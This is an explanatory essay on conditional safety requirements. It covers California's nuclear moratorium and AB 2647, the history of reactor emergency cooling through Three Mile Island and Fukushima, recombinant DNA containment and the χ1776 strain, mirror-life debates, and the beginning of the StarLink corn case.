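California passed its law in 1976, a year before Sweden. The law bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until the commission finds that a demonstrated, federally approved technology exists for disposing of high-level waste. A companion provision sets a similar condition for reprocessing. The legislature exempted plants that were already seeking permits, so Diablo Canyon, on the central coast, could open in 1985. It still supplies almost 9% of the electricity generated in the state.

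The Energy Commission has never made the finding, according to the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 2647* (2026), and neither has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The federal regulator did conclude in 1984 that disposal was technically feasible, but engineers can judge something feasible before anyone has done it, whereas a "demonstrated" technology has been shown to work. Both governments were waiting for the same repository, but California made new reactors wait for it too, while the federal government did not.

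The utility Pacific Gas & Electric challenged the law, and in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld it. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) summarizes the Court's reasoning. Only the federal government may regulate the safety of nuclear plants, but a state may decide whether they make economic sense. California could make new plants wait because a plant with nowhere to send its waste could run up costs that nobody can estimate in advance.

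California's condition is therefore legally about money, which affects the argument over dry casks. Someone could fully accept that the casks have a good safety record so far and still point out that the final cost of the waste is unknown.

California's law also had a weakness that Sweden's did not. In Sweden, the utilities that had to wait were the ones responsible for meeting the condition, so they could work on a solution themselves. In California, only the federal government could open a repository. The state's electricity customers have paid billions of dollars towards one, but neither they nor the utilities could get it built. The moratorium did prevent waste from new plants, as no company has proposed one since, but it gave the federal government little reason to open a repository.

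### What became of AB 2647

California legislators have repeatedly tried to repeal or loosen the moratorium. The Assembly committee lists seven other bills between 2007 and 2026, some of which would have exempted small reactors. All seven stalled in that committee.

AB 2647, by Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, originally took the same approach. Davis Vanguard (2026) reported that it would have exempted any reactor whose design the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed. Such a licence is evidence about the reactor and doesn't show that there is anywhere to put its spent fuel, so the exemption would have let plants go ahead without meeting the waste condition.

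On 16 April 2026, four days before the bill's first committee hearing, amendments removed the exemption and turned the bill into an order for a study. Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* carried an advocacy group's statement welcoming the bill's "defeat", which is misleading because only the exemption had failed. The Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026) warned that the supporters and opponents on its list had taken their positions on the earlier version.

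The Assembly agreed to the amended bill by 71 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 30 September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), requires the Energy Commission to assess the potential of new nuclear plants by 1 January 2028. The deadline had been July 2027, but the Senate committee thought that too soon for a rigorous study. The assessment must cover ways to store and dispose of the waste, their costs, and possible changes to the moratorium. The waste conditions remain in force until the legislature acts on the assessment.

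The law also lets state agencies consider nuclear power in their long-term planning despite the moratorium. According to Calderon, the agencies had left it out of their 2021 modelling of a carbon-free grid because of the 1976 law. If so, a rule about building reactors had also discouraged the state from studying them. That is hard to justify, because a legislature can't sensibly decide whether to keep a moratorium on nuclear power if its own agencies avoid studying it.

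### Removing a condition without meeting it

New Jersey and some other states have recently removed similar waste conditions from their laws. A company that wants to build a reactor there can now apply, just as it could if the condition had been met. But meeting the condition would have required good evidence of a place for the spent fuel to go, and removing it does nothing to provide one.

Removing the condition can still be the right decision. A legislature might conclude that dry casks are safe for as long as anyone can plan, that the cost of storage is tolerable, and that the original condition was stricter than safety required. It would then be arguing that the consequences of never building a repository are mild enough to accept. That argument is respectable, but it needs evidence about storage costs, the casks and the institutions that will look after them. Fifty years without a repository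 is not such evidence, and neither is growing demand for electricity, though demand does affect how much risk is worth taking.

Sweden also removed its condition when it replaced the Stipulation Act in 1984, but the change attracted less notice because the government had already declared the condition met.

### Gates that can never open

A legal condition that nobody could ever meet, such as "absolutely safe", is also in effect a ban. KBS Project pointed out that no human activity is absolutely safe in the strict sense. Folkkampanjen agreed that completely safe storage was technically impossible, and argued that the Act should therefore have stopped any more reactors from starting. On that view, no result from a drill hole or a corrosion test could have changed the answer, and the utilities would have been spending money on research that could not succeed.

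One reply is that parliament never meant the words so strictly, since the committee that handled the bill had said it did not intend a "draconian" reading. But the Act gave no figure for how safe was safe enough, so parties that disagreed about nuclear power could vote for the same words and expect opposite results. Politicians then had to choose a lower standard while finished reactors waited. A more modest condition might have protected the public better. For example, the Act could have set a maximum radiation dose at the nearest well and required a minimum number of test holes in the rock the owner proposed to use. An owner could have met those requirements, and a board would have found it much harder to approve rock that nobody had drilled.

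California's condition is strict, but Finland's progress suggests that it can be met. A company that wants to build a reactor can fairly complain that political deadlock in Washington has made the condition impossible to meet in practice, for reasons unrelated to the quality of any reactor, but the law was partly meant to guard against such deadlock. Anyone who tells regulators to expect a repository can hardly also argue that waiting for one amounts to a permanent ban. They could argue that a repository isn't needed for safety, but then they should ask the legislature to remove the condition and explain why.

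Blocking new reactors also has risks. The Southern California Public Power Authority, which supported AB 2647, told the Senate committee that natural gas plants now provide the reliability that advanced reactors might offer. If California burns more gas because it has no new reactors, it avoids some nuclear waste but produces more air pollution and carbon dioxide. Whether that is better overall depends on how much gas the reactors would replace, and the study due in 2028 is supposed to compare the effects of the different energy sources.

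## Reactor accidents: safe provided the core stays cooled

The safety of the reactors that produce the waste also depends on a condition, that water keeps covering the core, which holds the fuel. American regulators began to rely more heavily on this condition in the late 1960s, when they stopped trusting the building around a large reactor to hold if the core melted. They then took more than ten years to test the emergency cooling on a working reactor. The tests went well, but cores still melted in Pennsylvania in 1979 and in Japan in 2011 because those accidents began in ways the safety argument had largely left out.

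### Heat after shutdown

Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms in the fuel are radioactive and go on producing *decay heat*. This is 6 or 7% of full power just after shutdown, and falls to roughly 1% after an hour and half a percent after a day. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel overheats and eventually melts.

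Engineers worried most about a break in one of the large pipes that feed water to the core. Plants therefore have an emergency core cooling system, a set of tanks and pumps that rapidly inject more water. They also have a containment building, a large, often domed structure that encloses the reactor and is meant to keep radioactive material in.

Experts were confident that the containment buildings of the small early plants would hold even if the core melted through its steel vessel. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how that confidence faded as utilities ordered much larger reactors and proposed to build them closer to cities. A larger core gives off more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might set off an explosion that broke the building open, or it might burn through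 the concrete floor, a scenario known as the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be heading down into the earth, as if toward China.

In 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a task force on emergency core cooling. In its October 1967 report, the task force called a meltdown improbable and the emergency cooling designs reliable, but conceded that the containment could fail if the cooling did.

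Until then, the public was thought to be safe if either the cooling or the containment worked. Now the AEC could not count on the containment of a large reactor in the worst case, so most of the safety argument depended on the emergency cooling, which was no more reliable than before. The AEC also had little evidence about how reliable the cooling was. Since the early 1960s it had been planning an experimental reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), to study such accidents. But the project was badly managed, and it was short of funds partly because the AEC diverted money from it to a new type of reactor, the fast breeder.

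### The Idaho tests and the 1971 criteria

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments for LOFT. They used an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet for a real one. They let the cooling water escape, as it would from a broken pipe, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

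This did not show that the cooling would fail in a real plant, because the model differed in size, design and water channels. But nobody had predicted the result, and the AEC's confidence in emergency cooling came largely from the same prediction methods.

The AEC was under pressure to license plants faster, and it kept the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it published interim criteria for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished work. The criteria in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power. This improved safety, because a cooler core is easier to protect in an accident. The AEC's director of regulation, Harold Price, said that nobody could guarantee absolute safety but that he was "confident that these criteria will assure" adequate cooling.

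When news of the experiments got out, critics called for a halt to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then operating. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, described the interim criteria as "operationally vague and meaningless". Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories expressed similar doubts in milder terms. The AEC decided to hold public hearings.

### The hearings and the temperature limit

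The hearings began in early 1972, lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. They were much more open than the AEC's first response. The regulatory staff released internal memos and called witnesses who disagreed with them, including two colleagues. A coalition of about 60 groups and individuals critical of the AEC had more than 50 days to question witnesses.

The main criterion in the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) concerned the cladding, the thin zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel. Hot steam makes the cladding brittle, and if it shatters, the fuel becomes much harder to cool. The interim criteria had allowed a calculated peak cladding temperature of 2,300°F. The staff lowered this to 2,200°F (1,204°C), based on experiments with embrittled cladding, and added a limit on how much of the metal could oxidize. Other participants had argued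 for everything from a 2,700°F limit to a near-total halt in licensing. The final rule used the staff's figure, and the limit is still 2,200°F, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

The rule was precise but narrow. The calculations estimated how hot the cladding would get, assuming that a pipe had broken and that certain emergency equipment "functions according to its design". The hearings excluded what might cause such an accident, how likely it was, and what would happen if the cooling failed. The regulators later left out the consequences of failure for nuclear waste as well.

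The staff argued, reasonably, that an already enormous hearing could not cover every way a reactor might fail, and that other regulations dealt with issues such as the reliability of particular designs. But a plant could meet the temperature limit on paper without anyone having shown that the cooling equipment would be running when needed. The staff also noted that for some classes of reactor there was not yet an accepted method of calculating what would happen after a break smaller than half a square foot. They left those to case-by-case review.

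The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's outside safety experts, accepted the staff's position. Its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) still urged the industry to improve emergency cooling, even in designs that already met the criteria. It suggested, among other things, a system with enough water, delivered in enough different ways, that people could judge it adequate without complex calculations. This would have reduced the risk of the cooling failing and of a mistake in the argument that it would work.

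### What LOFT found

LOFT ran its first test with a nuclear core in December 1978, eleven years after the task force's report. By then Congress had split up the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). LOFT was a working 50-megawatt reactor, with a core about half as long as a commercial one. To simulate a broken pipe, operators opened fast-acting valves and let the cooling water rush out. Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989), in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, give the results of the first three large-break tests:

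| Test | Heat output at the start | Main coolant pumps | Peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | 25 MW | Left running | 516°C |
| May 1979 | 36 MW | Left running | 641°C |
| June 1982 | 36 MW | Stopped within a second | 804°C |

All three peaks were at least 400°C below the legal limit of 1,204°C. In the first two tests, the main pumps were still pushing water through the core, which cooled the fuel within seconds. In the third, engineers stopped the pumps almost immediately to prevent this early cooling. The fuel got hotter, but the emergency water cooled the whole core within 65 seconds. The fault in the 1970–71 experiments also mattered little, because only a small part of the emergency water bypassed the core.

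Modro and colleagues concluded that the effect on the core was "much less severe than initially anticipated" and that the emergency cooling was effective as designed. This vindicated the cooling system's designers and the AEC staff who had thought the early experiments misleading.

The computer models had not predicted the early cooling seen in the tests. Leach and Linebarger, in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, found that the models' errors were on the safe side but that the models needed improvement. Ten years later, newer models still could not calculate the early cooling well. This matters because engineers need models to apply results from a 50-megawatt reactor to one sixty times more powerful. The temperature sensors on the outside of the cladding could also have drawn off heat and made the fuel seem cooler than it was. Separate experiments showed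 that the sensors did lower the readings somewhat but that the early cooling was real. A margin of 400°C leaves a good deal of room for such errors.

The temperature limit has needed more revision than the cooling system. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed new criteria because researchers had discovered more ways cladding becomes brittle.

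LOFT therefore provided good evidence that emergency cooling works after a large pipe breaks. Its designers had focused on large breaks because they expected them to be the most severe test of the system. This standard engineering approach works if every smaller accident is also easier to handle.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, between the first and second of these tests, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. This accident led Sweden to hold its referendum. The leak was far smaller than one from a broken main pipe, and the emergency cooling came on automatically, as designed, but the operators then turned most of it off.

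The operators had been trained to watch the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally has a cushion of steam at the top to control the system's pressure. With the valve above it stuck open, the tank filled up even as the core was losing water. The operators thought the whole system was too full, and nothing on the control panel clearly showed otherwise, so they cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. About half the core melted. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

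Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but did not think their error explained why the accident happened. "The plant was safe provided the operators left the pumps running" is another true conditional, but it gives no reason to expect that they would.

The accident also showed that a small leak can be worse than a large break, which had been treated as the worst case. A large break is more violent but obvious, and in LOFT the automatic systems had dealt with it in about a minute. A small leak can go on for hours and be hard to recognize, which gives people time to make things worse. The President's Commission found that the NRC had focused mostly on large breaks.

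According to *Seventies*, an unsigned online history of reactor safety, a very similar accident had happened 18 months earlier at a plant of the same make, which was running at low power and escaped serious damage. A manager at the manufacturer drafted a memo telling operators how to respond, but it never reached them. Walker and Wellock confirm that other plants had had similar malfunctions and that nobody had collected or shared the information.

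The containment building held. Fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that could be attributed to the accident. Regulators had treated the building as a barrier that might fail since 1967, but they still required it, and it protected the public when the cooling failed. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building.

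After Three Mile Island, the NRC paid much more attention to control room operators. It tightened their training and licensing, promoted simulators, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It also sponsored studies of small leaks, opened an office to review operating experience from all plants, and required evacuation plans for everyone within 10 miles.

### Backups that fail together

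Most emergency pumps need electricity. A plant normally gets it from the grid, and if that fails it starts its own diesel generators. A *station blackout* is the loss of both. It is very unlikely if the two fail independently, but a single event can disable both. In 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups.

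Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant has two emergency generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when the grid goes down. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. Now add a 0.5% chance that whatever brought down the grid also floods the room where both generators stand. The chance of losing both rises to about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as high. A third generator in the same room would barely reduce it.

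A 1988 Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule requires every American plant to be able to keep its core cool through a station blackout of a specified length and then recover. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan cites an American count of four near-blackouts up to 1998, from causes such as hurricanes and tornadoes. The rule is still conditional, because a plant prepared for eight hours without power is in danger if the power stays off longer, but the plant's owner must at least work out what happens during those eight hours.

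### Japan's guideline on power loss

Two years later, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission took a different approach in Guideline 27 of its 1990 design guidelines. A reactor had to stay cool through a short blackout, but designers did not need to consider a long one, because they could count on someone restoring the grid or repairing the generators. The guideline was still in force in April 2011, according to the Japan Times' *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011).

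Under the guideline, designers were to assume that the unproven condition held, so they had no duty to plan for its failure. They also had little control over the condition, since restoring the grid after a disaster depends on power lines, roads and repair crews.

A working group considered revising the guideline in the early 1990s. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports, based on newly released documents, that in October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why plants did not need to prepare for blackouts of more than 30 minutes. The regulator was asking the companies that would have to pay for any new equipment to argue that they did not need it. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plants, replied that "sufficient safety will be secured"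 as long as operators ran the plants properly, and pointed to the reliability of its emergency power. In 1993 the working group concluded that a serious problem was unlikely and left the guideline unchanged.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the Fukushima No. 1 plant from the grid. The emergency generators started, but a tsunami then flooded the plant and knocked out nearly all its remaining power. Workers could not restore power in time, and three of the six reactors melted down. Large amounts of radioactive material escaped, unlike at Three Mile Island.

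TEPCO later acknowledged that its design could handle the loss of outside power or the failure of any one system, but not a natural disaster that disabled several at once. It also admitted that it had not thought seriously enough about a long blackout. The generators' record in ordinary service was little evidence of how they would perform when flooded with seawater, though TEPCO's 1992 assurance about emergency power might have been fair for ordinary breakdowns.

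Japan replaced its nuclear regulators in 2012. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority drew up requirements with a separate heading for station blackout, which the old guidelines had covered only in Guideline 27. The rules took effect in July 2013 and require plants to have additional backup power, including mobile generators. In the United States, the NRC also went beyond its 1988 rule. In 2012 it ordered plants to obtain portable pumps and generators, and to plan for keeping the core cool even if the power does not come back.

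## Engineered microbes: safe provided they cannot survive outside the laboratory

American utilities ran large reactors for years before researchers tested emergency cooling on a working one. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to move genes between species instead agreed to hold back some experiments until somebody had built a bacterium too weak to live outside the laboratory. They had one within two years. Soon afterwards, many of them concluded that the ordinary laboratory strain had always been safe enough for most of this work.

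### The feared hazard

The new technique, *recombinant DNA*, joins DNA from different sources in a test tube and puts it into a living cell. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual procedure. A scientist takes a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, out of a bacterium and cuts it open with an enzyme. The scientist then joins a piece of DNA from another species, such as a frog, into the loop and puts the plasmid back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the frog DNA along with its own. This usually adds one gene or less to a cell that already has thousands.

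Most of these experiments used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice and can turn human cells cancerous. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* recounts that colleagues led by Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Berg's student Janet Mertz had already isolated a plasmid to carry the virus DNA, but that the experiment never went ahead.

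The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, described the wider worries in a draft environmental study, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). A bacterium might begin to make a toxin or a hormone, or pass its new genes to other microbes. NIH knew of no case of anyone creating a dangerous organism this way, and it had good reason to expect that escaped bacteria would die out, because foreign genes are usually a burden. It calculated that a new strain that made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural rival would fall to one cell in a million after about 200 generations, or a little over a week. This argument fails for genes that help a bacterium, such as those for antibiotic resistance.

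### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 a committee of scientists chaired by Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments until scientists had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". Either evidence that the danger was small or a reliable means of containing it could therefore end the pause.

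About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do about recombinant DNA research. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that most of the work should proceed "provided that appropriate safeguards, principally biological and physical barriers", were in place. Physical barriers such as sealed cabinets, filtered air and exit showers were familiar from work on infectious diseases. *Biological containment* was a new idea, which meant using bacteria and DNA carriers (plasmids or viruses) that could survive only under special laboratory conditions, so that an escape would do little harm.

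No suitable bacterium existed yet. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed at the meeting turning the standard strain of *E. coli* into a mutant that would destroy itself outside the laboratory, and volunteered to make it. The participants expected such strains "in the near future" and thought these could make the research safer by many orders of magnitude. They also admitted that little was known about how long even existing laboratory strains survived outside the laboratory.

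This was a forecast, much like the American regulators' forecast of a waste repository, but the participants did not let the riskier experiments proceed on the basis of it. Anyone who wanted to clone mammalian DNA, for example, was to wait for a host that had been shown not to grow well outside the laboratory. Researchers who used weakened hosts also had to test them rigorously first. Simpler experiments could go ahead at once with existing bacteria and ordinary precautions.

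### A limit of one in a hundred million

In June 1976 NIH replaced the voluntary Asilomar recommendations with guidelines for the research it funded. NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that these were stricter. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary microbiology laboratory) to P4 (an isolated facility where scientists work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets). They also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, with suitable plasmids or viruses. EK2 was a deliberately weakened version that had passed laboratory tests, and EK3 had also passed tests in animals.

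Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the combinations required for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert a random mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4, or P3 with an EK3 host | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 | EK2 |
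| Fish, frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Most plants and simpler organisms | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

The requirements were strictest for primate DNA because it was the most likely to contain viruses or genes that could affect people.

A host qualified as EK2 only if the inserted DNA survived in no more than one cell in 100 million under test conditions that imitated the natural environment. In NIH's *Appendix I*, from a later edition of the guidelines, the count includes DNA that has passed into other bacteria as well as DNA in surviving hosts, so a strain that died quickly but first transferred its plasmid to other bacteria would fail.

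The protection the limit gave depended on how many bacteria escaped. Singer expected a laboratory accident to involve a few hundred or a few thousand. If someone swallowed 1,000 cells of a strain that just met the limit, the chance that even one would survive with its new DNA was about one in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, and if all of it went down a drain, about 10,000 might survive. This is one reason the guidelines also limited cultures to 10 litres in experiments with DNA known to make harmful products.

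None of the experiments in the first three rows of the table could begin until a host passed. NIH prohibited some other experiments whatever the host, including those that used DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, and any deliberate release into the environment. Singer conceded that the best physical and biological containment together might well hold these organisms, but NIH still prohibited the experiments because of the "magnitude of the possible dangers, were containment to fail".

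NIH was confident in its rules because it believed that escape was very unlikely and that an escape would probably do little or no harm. It acknowledged that, with so little experience to draw on, both beliefs depended essentially on the judgment of scientists.

### Building χ1776

Curtiss called his strain χ1776 (chi-1776), after the American bicentennial. In his patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same* (1980), he describes the mutations he combined and what each was supposed to prevent:

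- The bacterium could not make diaminopimelic acid, an essential part of its cell wall that it was unlikely to find in nature. Without a supply, a growing cell burst.
- It could not make an ingredient of DNA. When that ran out, the cell died and its DNA, including any foreign genes, broke down.
- Bile killed it, so it should not survive in the gut. Detergents in sewage would also harm it.
- It could not repair damage from ultraviolet light, which made sunlight deadly.

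Bacteria multiply so fast that rare mutations can undo an engineered weakness. Curtiss reported that between one in ten million and one in a billion χ1776 cells regained their resistance to bile salts, which would be at least a thousand cells in a litre of dense culture. He dealt with this by deleting whole stretches of DNA where he could, or by disabling the same function twice. If two independent defects each revert in one cell in ten million, both revert in only one in 100 trillion. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, but growing conditions can change the surface of many bacteria at once.

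By January 1977 NIH had certified χ1776 as an EK2 host for use with either of two plasmids. It had also certified a weakened virus for carrying DNA into bacteria. Curtiss sat on the committee that evaluated such hosts, but applicants had to submit detailed data and the NIH director made the final decision. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 host. Other researchers later failed in every attempt to establish χ1776 in the guts of germ-free rats and mice, which should be easy to colonize because they contain no competing bacteria.

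The weaknesses that made the strain safe also made it fragile and hard to work with. The German culture collection DSMZ, in its entry *DSM 3804*, specifies growth at 30°C and supplements including diaminopimelic acid. Traces of detergent on badly rinsed glassware could harm the strain. Researchers who wanted to clone vertebrate genes had waited nearly two years after Asilomar for it, and those working with primate DNA still needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

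χ1776 wasn't even the safest strain Curtiss had. In the same patent, which he filed in September 1976, he described χ1976, whose DNA would break down faster after an escape. He called its combination of mutations a "vast improvement in safety" over the corresponding one in χ1776. NIH had set a threshold, and a host that passed it could be used even if a better one was on the way.

### Testing the hazard itself

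A host is safe whatever genes it carries, as long as it dies outside the laboratory. But using such a host doesn't test how dangerous those genes would be in a stronger bacterium. NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin investigated this by putting the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli*. If the original fear was right, the bacteria might infect mice with the virus.

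Opponents sued to stop the experiment, and a federal court refused to block it in March 1978. Rowe and Martin fed the bacteria to some mice and injected others with them. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the virus's DNA caused no infections. Some other forms of the recombinant DNA could infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. The test covered one virus in one animal, but it was demanding because polyoma infects mice very easily.

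By then, experts on infectious disease had reached a similar view from what they knew about *E. coli*. K-12 had lived in laboratories for decades and did not usually establish itself in the human gut. A bacterium needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, and one extra gene was very unlikely to supply them all. Talbot reports that experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Curtiss himself had come to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and wanted NIH to ease the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's description of a letter by Curtiss (1977).

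Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, thought this expertise should have come earlier. He wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who drew up the rules had particularly lacked advice from specialists in infection. The guidelines needed revising within six months, but NIH had not included a procedure for doing so. They stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years, while NIH dealt with public hearings, lawsuits and a dozen or more bills in Congress.

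The revised rules took effect in January 1979. They generally lowered containment levels, exempted the experiments that seemed least hazardous, and set out how to make further changes. NIH then amended them about every three months. Some scientists thought NIH was moving too fast when its advisory committee voted in September 1979 to exempt most work with *E. coli* K-12. But by 1983, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

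### Whether the condition was met or unnecessary

Curtiss met the condition in the narrow sense that his host, χ1776, passed a test NIH had set in advance. But NIH later relaxed the rules because the evidence suggested that ordinary K-12 would do little harm if it escaped, so most researchers went back to it even though it had never met the EK2 limit. χ1776 reduced the chance that an engineered microbe would survive outside the laboratory, while the Falmouth workshop and the mouse experiments lowered the estimate of the harm if one did. Either was a legitimate way to end the pause under the 1974 letter.

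In 1975 nobody could yet tell which hazards were imaginary, and the pause gave people time to collect some evidence. Fredrickson thought the initial caution was right, though he allowed that the affair might one day look like an aberration. Research did go more slowly than it needed to for several years, and some scientists complained that NIH had written imaginary hazards into its rules. A stronger criticism than calling the whole effort a waste is that NIH was slow to act on what it learned and could have called in the infection experts two years earlier.

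Millions of harmless clones are good evidence that the typical experiment is safe, but weaker evidence that the experiments NIH prohibited are safe, since hardly anyone was doing them. The present rules still take this into account. Most research with K-12 strains is now exempt, but the University of Utah's fact sheet lists exceptions for DNA from dangerous pathogens, genes for certain toxins, and cultures of more than 10 litres. All three were on the list of concerns in 1976.

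The condition was met quickly partly because the scientists who had to wait for a weakened host could build one themselves. The delay motivated them to do so, as Sweden's law on reactor waste had motivated its utilities. But the guidelines bound only institutions with federal funding. Congress never passed a law extending them to private companies, which followed them voluntarily except where a state or city made them compulsory.

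### Mirror life

Biologists have recently faced a similar choice about *mirror life* and have mostly reached the opposite conclusion about containment. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror bacterium might have produced these molecules cheaply.

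In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Several of them had worked towards making one, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up the project. They thought one was at least ten years away, so there was time to decide before anyone built it.

Immune systems recognize and destroy microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so the scientists worried that a mirror bacterium, whose molecules are reversed, might escape many of these defences in people, other animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. An earlier reassurance had been that such an organism would starve because it could not digest ordinary food, but some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and the scientists thought these might be enough for it to grow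 and spread.

They considered engineered safeguards, such as making the organism depend on a nutrient not found in nature, as Curtiss had done with χ1776, but judged them unreliable. A safeguard might fail through mutation or human error, and anyone who had learned to make a mirror bacterium could make another without the safeguard. A containment failure with K-12 would have released a fairly harmless bacterium, but one with mirror bacteria could release an organism that nobody knew how to stop. Containment would also be harder to test. Researchers could feed χ1776 to rats, but they would have to create a mirror bacterium before they could test its containment. They can, however, safely study separate mirror molecules and learn something about how immune systems respond to them.

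Sceptics reply that the danger is speculative, as it was in 1974. A mirror bacterium could use few of the available nutrients, so it might grow too poorly to compete with ordinary microbes, and immune systems might still detect it to some extent. Some also worry that restrictions aimed at an organism nobody is close to making will hold back useful chemistry now. The 38 scientists tried to address this worry by not seeking limits on mirror-molecule research, and they said they would reconsider their position if strong evidence showed that mirror organisms were safe. The uncertainty doesn't favour going ahead, because the harm from wrongly doing so might be irreversible.

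In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting, and many backed a call not to create mirror life. Later that year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The committee is advisory, so governments don't have to follow its recommendation. Scientists disagree about how early in the research to stop, and much of the argument concerns a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could be very useful for producing drugs and would not be alive, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

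## Genetically modified crops: safe provided growers and handlers follow the rules

Roy Curtiss could test his weakened bacterium before anyone relied on it, because the protection came from its own mutations. American regulators who approved two kinds of genetically modified crop relied instead on the conduct of thousands of farmers, grain merchants and spraying contractors, most of whom had promised the regulator nothing. One was StarLink, a corn that the government allowed in animal feed but not in human food, and which turned up in taco shells in its third season. The other was a set of soybean and cotton varieties that farmers can spray with the weedkiller dicamba, which has repeatedly drifted onto other people's land. The two cases differ on whether the product is harmful, which is a separate question from whether people can keep to the rules.

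### StarLink's feed-only approval

StarLink carried a soil bacterium's gene for Cry9C, a protein that kills the European corn borer, a major pest. Since the plant made its own pesticide, it needed approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which worried that Cry9C might cause allergies. CTAHR's *GMOs and Human Health III*, a University of Hawaii bulletin, explains that the protein broke down too slowly in a simulated human stomach. Few proteins that resist digestion are allergens, but the resistance made it more likely that Cry9C was one. Tests for allergenicity were inconclusive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *StarLink Corn*.

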